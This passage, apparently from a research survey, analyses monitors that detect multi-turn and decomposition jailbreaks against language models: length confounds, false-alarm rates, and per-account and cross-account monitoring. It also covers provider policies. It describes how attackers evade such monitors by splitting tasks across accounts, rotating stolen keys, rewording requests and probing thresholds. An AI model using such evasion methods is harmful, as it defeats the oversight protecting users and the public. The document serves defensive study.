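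To make the conversations equal in length, Ozmen and Majumdar took the 2,926 with at least six turns, of which 21.9% were successful attacks, and cut each to its first six turns. The classifiers' AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They found about two thirds of the successful attacks, but only about 30% of the conversations they flagged were successful attacks.

A simple model gives an idea of how much of the original score came from length. Let *a* be the distance between the average successful attack and the average failed one in length, and *b* the distance in the shape of the path, both in standard deviations. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions, then

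AUC = Φ(√(*a*² + *b*²) / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With equal lengths *a* is zero, and an AUC of 0.70 gives *b* = 0.74. The original 0.991 then requires *a* = 3.27. Length alone would have given an AUC of 0.990, so the shape of the path added almost nothing. The calculation is only approximate, since all failed attacks had exactly eight turns, which is nothing like a normal distribution.

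The equal-length test includes all of the roughly 2,300 failed attacks but only about 640 of the 5,200 successful ones, because the others ended before the sixth turn. The result therefore covers only unusually slow successes. Some of these succeeded on the sixth turn itself, so the classifiers' input included the harmful reply. When the input was limited to the first two turns, the best AUC was 0.61.

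The test contained only attacks and scored detectors on how well they predicted which would succeed. A perfect attack detector would have flagged every conversation and scored an AUC of 0.5. This makes the comparison with Llama Guard 4 hard to interpret, because Llama Guard is designed to recognise unsafe content, not to predict whether an attack will succeed. Its AUC was 0.57 with all six turns and 0.49 with the first four, which Ozmen and Majumdar consider a weakness of content filters.

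The length problem also affects tests with harmless conversations, such as the CoSafe collection, where counting turns is enough for a perfect score. But a live monitor can't use a conversation's final length, because at the third turn the user may stop or continue to the eighth.

This matters for any detector that uses request size, because requests grow with the number of turns. At 600 tokens per turn, the last request has about 1,800 tokens in a three-turn conversation and 4,800 in an eight-turn one. A classifier trained on Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks could learn to associate a small final request with a successful attack. If the same classifier were trained on a dataset with long attacks and short harmless chats, it would learn to associate large requests with danger and flag people for having long conversations.

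Less obvious measures have the same problem. The total number of refusals and the highest risk score so far can rise but not fall as a conversation continues. A CUSUM drifts upwards in long conversations if its allowance is too small.

Matching the number of turns removes most of this problem for detectors of gradual escalation. For context-stuffing, request size is real evidence of an attack, so making every request the same size would remove that evidence. A fair test would instead need many honest users with long documents and long agent sessions, and would compare each request with what is normal at that point in a session. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal lengths, and using the difference to measure the problem.

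Of the detectors in the first table, SafeDream has the best control for length, because its harmless conversations had about as many turns as the attacks. Hu and colleagues also tried to control for length by adding 278 long harmless conversations to their test, but the test also includes about 1,100 attacks from sources built to contain long attacks. They don't report results by length, so we can't easily tell whether they added enough harmless conversations.

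### Invented and real harmless conversations

The choice of harmless examples can matter as much as their length. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this with GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the prompt with an agreeable reply such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which is the set of changes to the model's parameters that would make that reply more likely. If the gradient resembles the one for known unsafe prompts, the prompt gets a high score. The detector runs before the model replies, and its input includes the user's messages but not the model's replies.

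One study used 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people and scored each conversation by its most suspicious run of three consecutive user messages. The AUC was 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects such as cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The threshold chosen on the Gemini conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 91% of the WildChat conversations.

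Length explains part of this drop too, because a longer conversation has more stretches that might get a high score. Most of the invented conversations had only two turns, while the researchers chose the real ones to match the lengths of the attacks. The real conversations also included some jailbreak attempts, so some of the apparent false alarms were justified. The original threshold is still unusable despite both factors.

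The next table shows how the AUC against real conversations changed with the amount of text scored at once. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful automated attacks.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
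| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since harmless messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction. But on Qwen the detector worked best with the whole history, so this explanation doesn't hold for every model. The best setting, checking one message at a time on Llama, caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a 10% false positive rate.

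The results for Crescendo were worse than chance in most settings, so ordinary conversations usually scored as more dangerous than the attacks. The Crescendo conversations averaged about three user turns, which gave them fewer chances of a high score, but the results were just as bad when the detector gave each conversation a single score for all its messages together. The main reason is probably that the user's messages are polite and formal, while most of the harmful content is in the replies. Llama Guard 3 also did worse than chance when it could read only the user's messages, with an AUC of 0.19 for the whole history.

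A monitor meant to catch Crescendo should therefore also read the model's replies. It then has to wait until the model has answered at least once, so better evidence means later detection. SafeDream partly avoids this tradeoff by reading the earlier replies but not the one the model is about to write.

### When attacks are rare

A test set usually contains far more attacks than real traffic does. The share of alarms that are justified, called precision, depends on how common attacks are. If a share *p* of conversations are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

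precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In Corll's test, about one conversation in 18 was an attack. The formula raised 534 correct alarms and 121 false ones, a precision of 81.5%. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a million conversations would contain 100 attacks. With the same recall and false positive rate, the formula would catch about 91 of them and raise about 12,000 false alarms, so precision would be 0.75%. Reviewers would have to read over 130 flagged conversations for every attack they found.

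| Detector | 1 attack in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak and accumulation formula | 43% | 7.0% | 0.75% |
| Hierarchical detector | 25% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| SafeDream (XGuard-Train) | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

These rates are illustrations, since none of the studies measured how common attacks are in real use. The table's figures also hold only if recall and false positive rates stay the same outside the test. Given Sheta and colleagues' results, that seems optimistic for any detector whose harmless examples came mostly from a language model.

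Even perfect recall would raise the precision of Corll's formula only from 0.75% to 0.83% if one in 10,000 conversations were an attack. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless conversations. Corll's test included 10,066 harmless conversations, too few to confirm such a low rate. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could still have been 0.03%.

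False alarms also add up for each user. At 1.2% per conversation, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. They probably aren't, and people who enjoy role-play would get far more than their share. A permanent refusal like Ma and colleagues' would be hard to justify from such an alarm, but a closer automatic check might be acceptable.

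### Which comparisons are fair

These detectors can't be ranked by their recall figures, because the studies count different things. Corll counts any conversation with enough manipulative phrases as an attack, whether or not it would have worked. Yan and colleagues can calculate a lead only if the model complies at some turn. Hu and colleagues note that some of their sources label all attempts as jailbreaks, while others label only successful ones. Zhang and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, report how many attacks still succeed, which also depends on how well the model resists on its own.

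SafeMTData is the closest thing to a shared test. SafeDream caught 89.7% of the attacks in it and Corll's formula caught none, a difference much too large for the set-up to explain. Searching for typical phrases, as Corll's formula does, evidently doesn't work against this type of attack. But SafeDream had a false positive rate of 8.0%, and the two studies used different harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues used SafeMTData as a source of 192 harmless conversations rather than attacks, so papers that name the same dataset may not be using the same data.

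Comparisons within one study are more reliable if only one thing changes. This is true of Hu and colleagues' comparison with averaging, the tests of SafeDream with and without CUSUM, Sheta and colleagues' comparison of different amounts of context, and the attack success rates with and without CQA. They give good evidence about what helps in each system, though not necessarily in others. Comparisons between a new detector and existing guardrails are weaker, because the new detector has usually been trained on attacks like those in the test, while the guardrails run with their default settings. The two rival defences in the THRD study were designed for single prompts.

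To rank the detectors fairly, researchers would have to run them all on the same conversations, with each detector's threshold set to give the same false positive rate on real harmless traffic. The harmless conversations would have to match the attacks in length, and some of the attacks would have to be types that none of the detectors had been trained on.

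## What if the steps are spread over many sessions or accounts?

All the detectors compared above judge one conversation at a time, so their records reset whenever the user starts a new one. For example, if a CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, an attacker whose requests all score 1.0 adds 0.5 to the total with each request and triggers the alarm on the tenth. If the attacker starts a new conversation after every five requests, the total never exceeds 2.5, even after hundreds of requests.

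Starting a new conversation also removes the earlier answers that an attack like Crescendo depends on. A decomposition attack avoids this problem by splitting a harmful task into self-contained questions and combining the answers elsewhere. No question has to be more harmful than the one before, so there may be no escalation to detect. The evidence of an attack is that the questions are parts of the same task.

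To detect an attack spread over many sessions or accounts, a provider needs a record that outlasts each conversation. Per-user state records one account's requests across all its conversations, while cross-user state also links requests from different accounts. Brown and colleagues note that the idea comes from defences for image classifiers that compare each new query with earlier ones.

### One account, many conversations

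The biology questions on which Crescendo got only 13% correct answers from GPT-5 belong to a benchmark that Brown and colleagues designed to test per-user state. Splitting a question up makes sense only if a strong model would refuse it and a weak model without safety training can't answer it. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing test to make them more dangerous, which gave 4,800 candidates. Three strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of these, and Claude refused 1,227 of those. The final set contains the 50 biology questions that two weak models usually got wrong. The benchmark treats the agreed answers as correct, but all three strong models could have made the same mistake.

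In the attack, a weak model splits up the question, a strong model answers the parts, and the weak model picks the final answer. With GPT-5 as the strong model, this raised the share of correct answers from 1.3% to 45.3%. Training the weak model to split questions better raised it to 50.6%. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses, because the weak model can always choose one of the options, whereas a refusal counts as wrong.

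Brown and colleagues tested whether a guardrail could pick out the attacker's prompts one at a time. The harmless examples came from questions in the original test, which the strong models answer. These also dealt with sensitive biology, so the test was harder than ordinary traffic would be. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split-up questions. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

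The simplest form of per-user state is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the account's most recent prompts (fewer than 100 in these tests). The window worked when about half the prompts were harmful, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of it by asking enough harmless questions. Brown and colleagues' alternative keeps the prompts with the highest risk scores, however old they are. For simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts, they kept up to 30 and gave them to a language model, which classified the user as harmful or not. The service refuses all further requests from users classified as harmful.

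This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read the prompts, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller, specially trained Llama Guard. Adding many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier.

One likely reason is that the buffer also collects honest users' most suspicious prompts. If 5% of a biologist's harmless questions score high, 20 questions add one high-scoring prompt to the buffer, while 400 add 20, enough to fill two thirds of it. Such a monitor therefore has to adjust for how much each person uses the service. The test can't show how large that adjustment should be, because the researchers built each user from randomly drawn prompts, whereas a real person's questions are related to one another.

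### Linking requests from different accounts

Per-user state doesn't help if the attacker uses a different account for each part. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this case. It handles each request as follows:

1. A language model gives the current conversation a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1, as an ordinary guardrail would.
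2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest scores.
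5. If the sum is large enough and enough of the requests have at least a moderate score, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse. A new request that is very suspicious by itself also triggers this review.

Suppose five accounts send related requests with scores of 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and a review requires a total of 2. A guardrail that blocks at 0.8 would let all five through, but the fifth request brings the total to 2.10, so it goes to the judge. The judge is instructed to treat similar evidence from separate sessions as stronger than repetition within one.

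Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The compute-intensive review is also rare, so only the slowest 1% or so of requests took noticeably longer than with a standard monitor.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one model planned a cybersecurity task and gave small parts of it to agents with separate contexts. The planning model couldn't solve any of the tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% when a stronger model did the parts. A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of the distributed ones at modest false positive rates.

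They then mixed the attacks into harmless traffic from coding agents and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-user | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
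| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-user | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-user | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that the cross-user monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. This is clearest at high recall. The cross-user monitor reached up to 87% recall with a false positive rate of no more than 3.1% with the smaller amount of traffic, but its false positive rate was 4.3% at 85% recall with the larger amount. The standard monitor had a 9% false positive rate at the same recall, and extra traffic should hardly affect its accuracy because it has no memory.

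The paper doesn't isolate the cause, but adding up the highest scores probably leads to some loss. If 1% of harmless requests get a moderate score, a cluster of 50 requests will usually contain at most one with such a score, while a cluster of 5,000 will contain about 50. The larger cluster can trigger a review even if it contains no attacker, so the defender has to raise the threshold.

The cross-user monitor also reacted sooner. At the 99th percentile, the attacker completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, about 30% fewer than the 37.2 under the standard monitor. Some of that gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones earlier, because the calculation counts a missed attack at its full length, and the cross-user monitor had a recall of 85% at this setting, compared with 68% for the standard one.

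The same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did both the scoring and the final review, so the improvement came from more evidence rather than a stronger judge. But attacks were probably far more common in the test than in real traffic, making up about one conversation in a hundred even in the larger version. That version had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 harmless conversations contained a refusal. If attacks are rarer, harmless conversations would make up an even larger share of those refused.

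Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across several clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version examines nearby clusters as a group and keeps only the most suspicious evidence. An attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still get some through.

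In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt in different sessions and under different user names. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, whereas within a conversation the rate rose early and then levelled off. This supports the earlier suggestion that a monitor should count repeated tries across conversations.

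### When innocent users need the same answers

The monitor in *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of requests, not account information, on the assumption that attackers can fake everything else. One encoder learns to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if they are about different subjects. This could also group harmless users who ask about related topics, so a second encoder, which the training leaves unchanged, checks the first. In a stream built from 3.62 million requests, the monitor detected over 76% of harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

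Four months later, the same lead author published a much more pessimistic result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that a request can show which piece of a task somebody wants, but not who will combine the pieces. Suppose an attacker and ten innocent users all ask for the same harmless-looking function, and nothing in the text or account details distinguishes them. The service can stop the attack for certain only by refusing all eleven. If it refuses all of them half the time, it stops half the attacks and refuses five innocent requests on average.

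In general, if the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that any monitor can guarantee is

1 − *B*/*D*

until it reaches zero. Here *B* is the average number of innocent requests refused. To find *D*, take the piece of each task that the fewest innocent users ask for, and add up the numbers of those users' requests. The monitor can't do better by using a cleverer classifier, because the formula already assumes that it knows exactly what each request provides.

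The researchers tested this with 91 programming tasks for cyberattacks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. One monitor had a perfect record of which function each request provides, and the attacker could use a new account for every request. The table shows results from the main test and the theoretical result for a monitor that also knows who receives each answer.

| What the monitor knows | Attacks that succeed | Innocent requests for the same functions refused |
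|---|---|---|
| Every function requested, with a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Every function requested, with one record for all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Every function requested and who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who uses many accounts looks like many harmless users if the monitor keeps a separate record for each account, but pooling the accounts in one record can make innocent users' requests look like an attack. The best realistic monitor tested still let 97.6% of attacks through when it could refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. A version of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor blocked nothing at the setting that met these limits. TwinGate also blocked nothing within the limits, and its other settings that met the 1% limit refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

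These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used harmless traffic from general coding and web tasks, and accepted false positive rates up to 4.3%. Their monitor can work if the parts of an attack resemble one another more than they resemble honest users' requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues deliberately removed that difference. In their second set of tasks, one monitor cut the attack success rate on the first attempt to about 40% when each attack request had only one innocent counterpart. With more than 11 counterparts, no monitor within the limits got it below 99%. Nobody has measured which situation is closer to real use, and the answer probably varies by subject, since far more people need help with file handling than with dangerous pathogens.

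Account history can also help if honest users keep the same accounts for a long time and attackers arrive on new ones, because a monitor can then refuse certain requests from unfamiliar accounts. In the most favourable case, this stopped every attack while refusing 0.8% of innocent requests. The benefit mostly disappears if attackers can try again after a refusal. When the monitor could refuse at most 1% of innocent requests, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Attackers learn from each refusal what gets through, and the service never finds out whether the people it refused were attackers.

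### How easily attackers replace accounts

The best-documented real case of a split-up attack dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Its software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators told Claude that they worked for security companies.

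Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. The operation made several requests per second at its peak, so even a simple measure of volume might have raised suspicion. Anthropic doesn't say how the group divided the work among its accounts. The case therefore shows that a provider can detect an attack split into innocuous-looking tasks by looking at activity over time, but not whether the provider must combine data across users to do so.

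More recent cases show how easily attackers can get and replace accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers several campaigns to copy the abilities of its models. These aren't gradual attacks, but they require the same supply of accounts. The company attributes the largest to Alibaba, which it says used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

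When a campaign uses thousands of accounts, each one can look fairly ordinary. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A developer's coding agent would make that many requests in about seven hours at the average pace of the tasks Zhu and colleagues recorded. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that such networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, so a monitor limited to one platform's log would miss part of the series.

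Rotating accounts still takes effort. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers need new payment details and may have to pass new identity checks, and that frequent switching can itself look unusual. Stricter identity checks would make rotation harder, but they would also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Attackers can also get past such checks, as one criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 cases did on financial exchanges and online marketplaces by automating the process.

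An attacker can also steal access keys from legitimate customers instead of opening accounts. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the real owners'. Each per-user record then mixes the attacker's behaviour with the owner's, and blocking the account cuts off the owner as well.

### Shared accounts and stored conversations

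Many accounts are used by more than one person even when they haven't been stolen. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send all its customers' questions through one account. If it has 3,000 customers and one in a hundred asks something suspicious in a given month, their questions fill a 30-prompt buffer and appear to come from a single, very worrying user. If the provider then refused all further requests from the account, the chatbot would stop working for every customer. The company could prevent this by sending a separate identifier for each customer, but the provider would have to trust it to do so honestly.

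Both kinds of state also require the provider to keep what people write. A monitor can't link requests made two months apart if the service keeps its records for only 30 days, as OpenAI does by default. Keeping only risk scores would be less intrusive, but the judge in both of the Brown studies needs the text itself. A buffer of 30 prompts is much smaller than a full history, but it holds the prompts that a classifier scored as riskiest, and for an honest user those could easily be about an overdose, a crime or a violent partner.

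Linking this material creates a further privacy problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language-model systems, argues that combining scattered pieces of information can reveal intimate details even if each piece is innocuous. These monitors find attackers in a worryingly similar way. With cross-user state, the judge also reads excerpts from several customers' conversations together. If it wrongly refuses an honest request, the provider can't fully explain the decision to that user, because part of the evidence comes from other customers' conversations.

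## What do AI providers watch, and what do they do after an alarm?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they look for patterns of misuse across an account's requests, as well as checking requests one by one. They describe the penalties in some detail but the signals only in general terms. They publish very little about their thresholds or how often they penalise innocent people.

### From one exchange to the whole account

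The best-documented system is still a per-request detector, though it uses a lot of context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by having the model write in coded language, which looked harmless because the output classifier didn't have access to the input. The newer exchange classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far.

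The researchers had people attack both versions and counted serious failures, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older version had 13 in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. At the older version's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, so the difference could easily be chance. A later version had five in 569,000, compared with about eleven expected at the older rate. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely, although the questions and the testers' rewards changed between tests.

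To save money, that later version has a cheap classifier read all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. After further changes, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic (500 exchanges per million), compared with 0.38% (3,800 per million) for Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers. Some of the flags must be correct, so the share of harmless exchanges flagged is probably below 0.05%. Nobody knows what share of real attacks the system catches.

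OpenAI reviews accounts as well as individual conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among its threats a user who combines "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts, products and tools. In every conversation, a fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block the reply. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. One sign that can lead to a penalty is "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", which is the clearest statement from any of the four providers that they look for gradual escalation.

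ChatGPT also carries some warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the model can use when relevant. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we don't know how many responses were still unsafe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a wrong note could affect an honest user's other conversations until it expires. The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

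Microsoft gives the fullest list of signals. When it monitors OpenAI models on the Azure cloud, it considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether it seems intentional and how the pattern is changing. It treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Google's *Abuse monitoring* is vaguer, and mentions manual review for a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". When Anthropic warns developers who build on its models, it bases the warning on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account.

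These signals mostly concern harmful content, and none of the descriptions mentions requests that grow in size. The closest is a Microsoft support reply, which told a customer that repeated or high-frequency calls can trigger a block. A user who slowly fills the context window with harmless text would therefore probably hit an ordinary usage limit before triggering an abuse monitor.

OpenAI runs a separate monitor for agents that act outside their user's instructions. The monitor can't link some developers' requests into one series because those requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so it can't automatically pause those conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether its misuse monitor has the same limitation.

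### What the providers keep to themselves

OpenAI says its public account summarizes an internal report that contains details attackers could use. This is a good reason to withhold thresholds, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them.

The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason to withhold false positive rates, because honest users would learn a lot from them and attackers fairly little. OpenAI reports in the system card for its earlier GPT-5.6 models that the misuse monitor caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test set. It gives no false positive rate beside these figures, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

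High recall on a fixed test set is also little assurance that a detector will stop people who keep trying. In every round of testing GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. An outside attacker would probably need longer, because the testers had unusually detailed access to the safeguards, including the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

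According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and received 52,000 appeals. It overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because some people with a good case never appeal and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful requests, such as opening one from an unsupported country.

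Some of the measures in these documents are only advice to customers. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that companies send a stable identifier for each of their end users. It also asks companies to stop blocked people from opening new accounts with them, and advises those that run cybersecurity agents to check each proposed action against what they have authorised. It is not known how many companies do any of this.

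### Responses, from mildest to most severe

The mildest response is to have a stronger classifier check the exchange. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a false alarm at the first stage has almost no effect on the user, because the second stage can still let the exchange through. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a version that users can notice, in which the service holds back a reply while it runs more checks. The delay is a small inconvenience for honest users, but an attacker who times the replies could learn which messages looked suspicious, including some that passed.

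The next step is a warning, which OpenAI sends for prohibited content and for attempts to get around its filters. A warning does little harm to an honest user and may stop someone who was only curious. But an attacker who receives one learns that the provider has noticed the account, and may switch to another.

Providers can also make the service stricter. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and may remove them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI can switch a high-risk account to a setting in which the model refuses most requests that have both defensive and harmful uses. This could make the service nearly useless to a security researcher, because even under the ordinary safeguards GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept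 exploit, compared with 92% under OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

If the provider doesn't disclose such a change, attackers have to guess whether their accounts are under suspicion, but honest users get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic routes some Claude Fable 5 questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. After a backlash, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Attackers also get these notices and can learn from them as they do from refusals.

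The obvious response to suspected context-stuffing is a smaller context or token limit. Google lists temporary usage limits among its measures but doesn't say whether they apply to tokens, and none of the four providers lists a smaller context window. A false alarm would affect some users more than others. A chat that grows by 600 tokens per turn would stay under a 50,000-token limit for 83 turns, while a coding agent might not be able to start. An attacker can find the limit by testing, but this matters less than with other responses because a token limit still works when the attacker knows it.

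A pause is much more disruptive. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend access to its most cyber-capable models while it reviews suspicious activity. Customers who want access back before seven days have passed must contact support. OpenAI admits that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work. The service returns a cybersecurity-specific error code, so honest developers can see what went wrong, but attackers can also learn which monitor to avoid. If a company hasn't sent identifiers for its users, one person's behaviour can cut off the whole organisation.

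An attacker learns nothing from human review until the provider acts on it. Microsoft normally starts with an automated review and brings in employees if the result isn't certain enough. At OpenAI, trained staff consider the content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and may dismiss the flag (*OpenAI's Our commitment to community safety, 2026*).

Honest users mainly lose privacy, even if they never set off an alarm. Google keeps prompts and replies from its Gemini developer service for 55 days. On its cloud platform, Google usually logs prompts only after flagging suspicious activity, but for Claude Mythos and Fable it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate.

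Suspension shuts an honest user out and can be hard to undo. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an end user's identifier after blocking it. Google warns in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which many people also use for email. Users can appeal, but Anthropic says its replies are slower than normal. An attacker learns only that the account has been suspended, and may have others ready, like the operators of the fraudulent account pools described earlier.

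When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. An automatic alarm should therefore trigger only minor responses that are easy to reverse, and a person should review the evidence before the provider suspends anyone.

### One long session, two explanations

In a hypothetical three-hour session, a coding agent sends a request every three minutes. The first request has 12,000 tokens, and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, so the 60th has 130,000. The model refuses the 31st, 44th and 52nd requests. The operator uses the token budget and the refusal count from the earlier examples, along with a running total of risk scores.

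| Check | Highest value in the session | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one request | 130,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 65% |
| Guardrail score of one request | 0.41 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Tokens in one hour, with cached ones counted at a tenth | 258,000 | 300,000 | 86% |
| CUSUM of risk scores | 3.6 | 5 | 72% |
| CUSUM of refusals | 3.2 | 5 | 64% |

No single check raises an alarm. But suppose the operator also reviews any session whose scores on the five checks average more than 70% of their limits. This one averages 74%, so a stronger classifier reads the whole session in the background. The result is inconclusive, so the session goes to a human reviewer. The agent keeps working in the meantime because the evidence is still too weak to justify a pause.

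The combined rule is less powerful than it looks because all five measures tend to rise as a session gets longer. Unless the operator sets the 70% level using long, legitimate coding sessions, the rule would mostly flag people who work for a long time.

The reviewer needs the provider's log as well as the latest transcript, because the user's software may have removed the refused messages from the transcript. Both of the following explanations fit the numbers in the first table.

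| What the reviewer checks | Long coding job | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| The added text | Source files and test results that the agent uses in its next steps | Long passages that neither the user nor the model mentions again |
| The three refused requests | Different parts of the program, such as a login test and a password tool | One forbidden subject, in different words each time |
| What followed each refusal | The agent moved on or the user explained the test | The user went back to the last accepted answer and took a smaller step |
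| The answers taken together | A working change to the program | Most of a procedure that the model would refuse to give if asked directly |
| The account's other sessions | Weeks of work on the same program | Similar attempts in several short conversations |

The combined answers are the strongest evidence because they show what the user has obtained, followed by the subject of the refusals. The other facts have more innocent explanations. A developer may paste in a huge file and never need it, many honest users have new accounts, and people often reword a question after a refusal. If the added text is too long to read, the reviewer can have a guardrail scan it in pieces for a buried request.

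If the flagged activity was a coding job, the reviewer dismisses the flag, and the only harm is that someone outside the company has read some of its source code. If it was an attack, the provider can suspend the account and search for related requests from other accounts.

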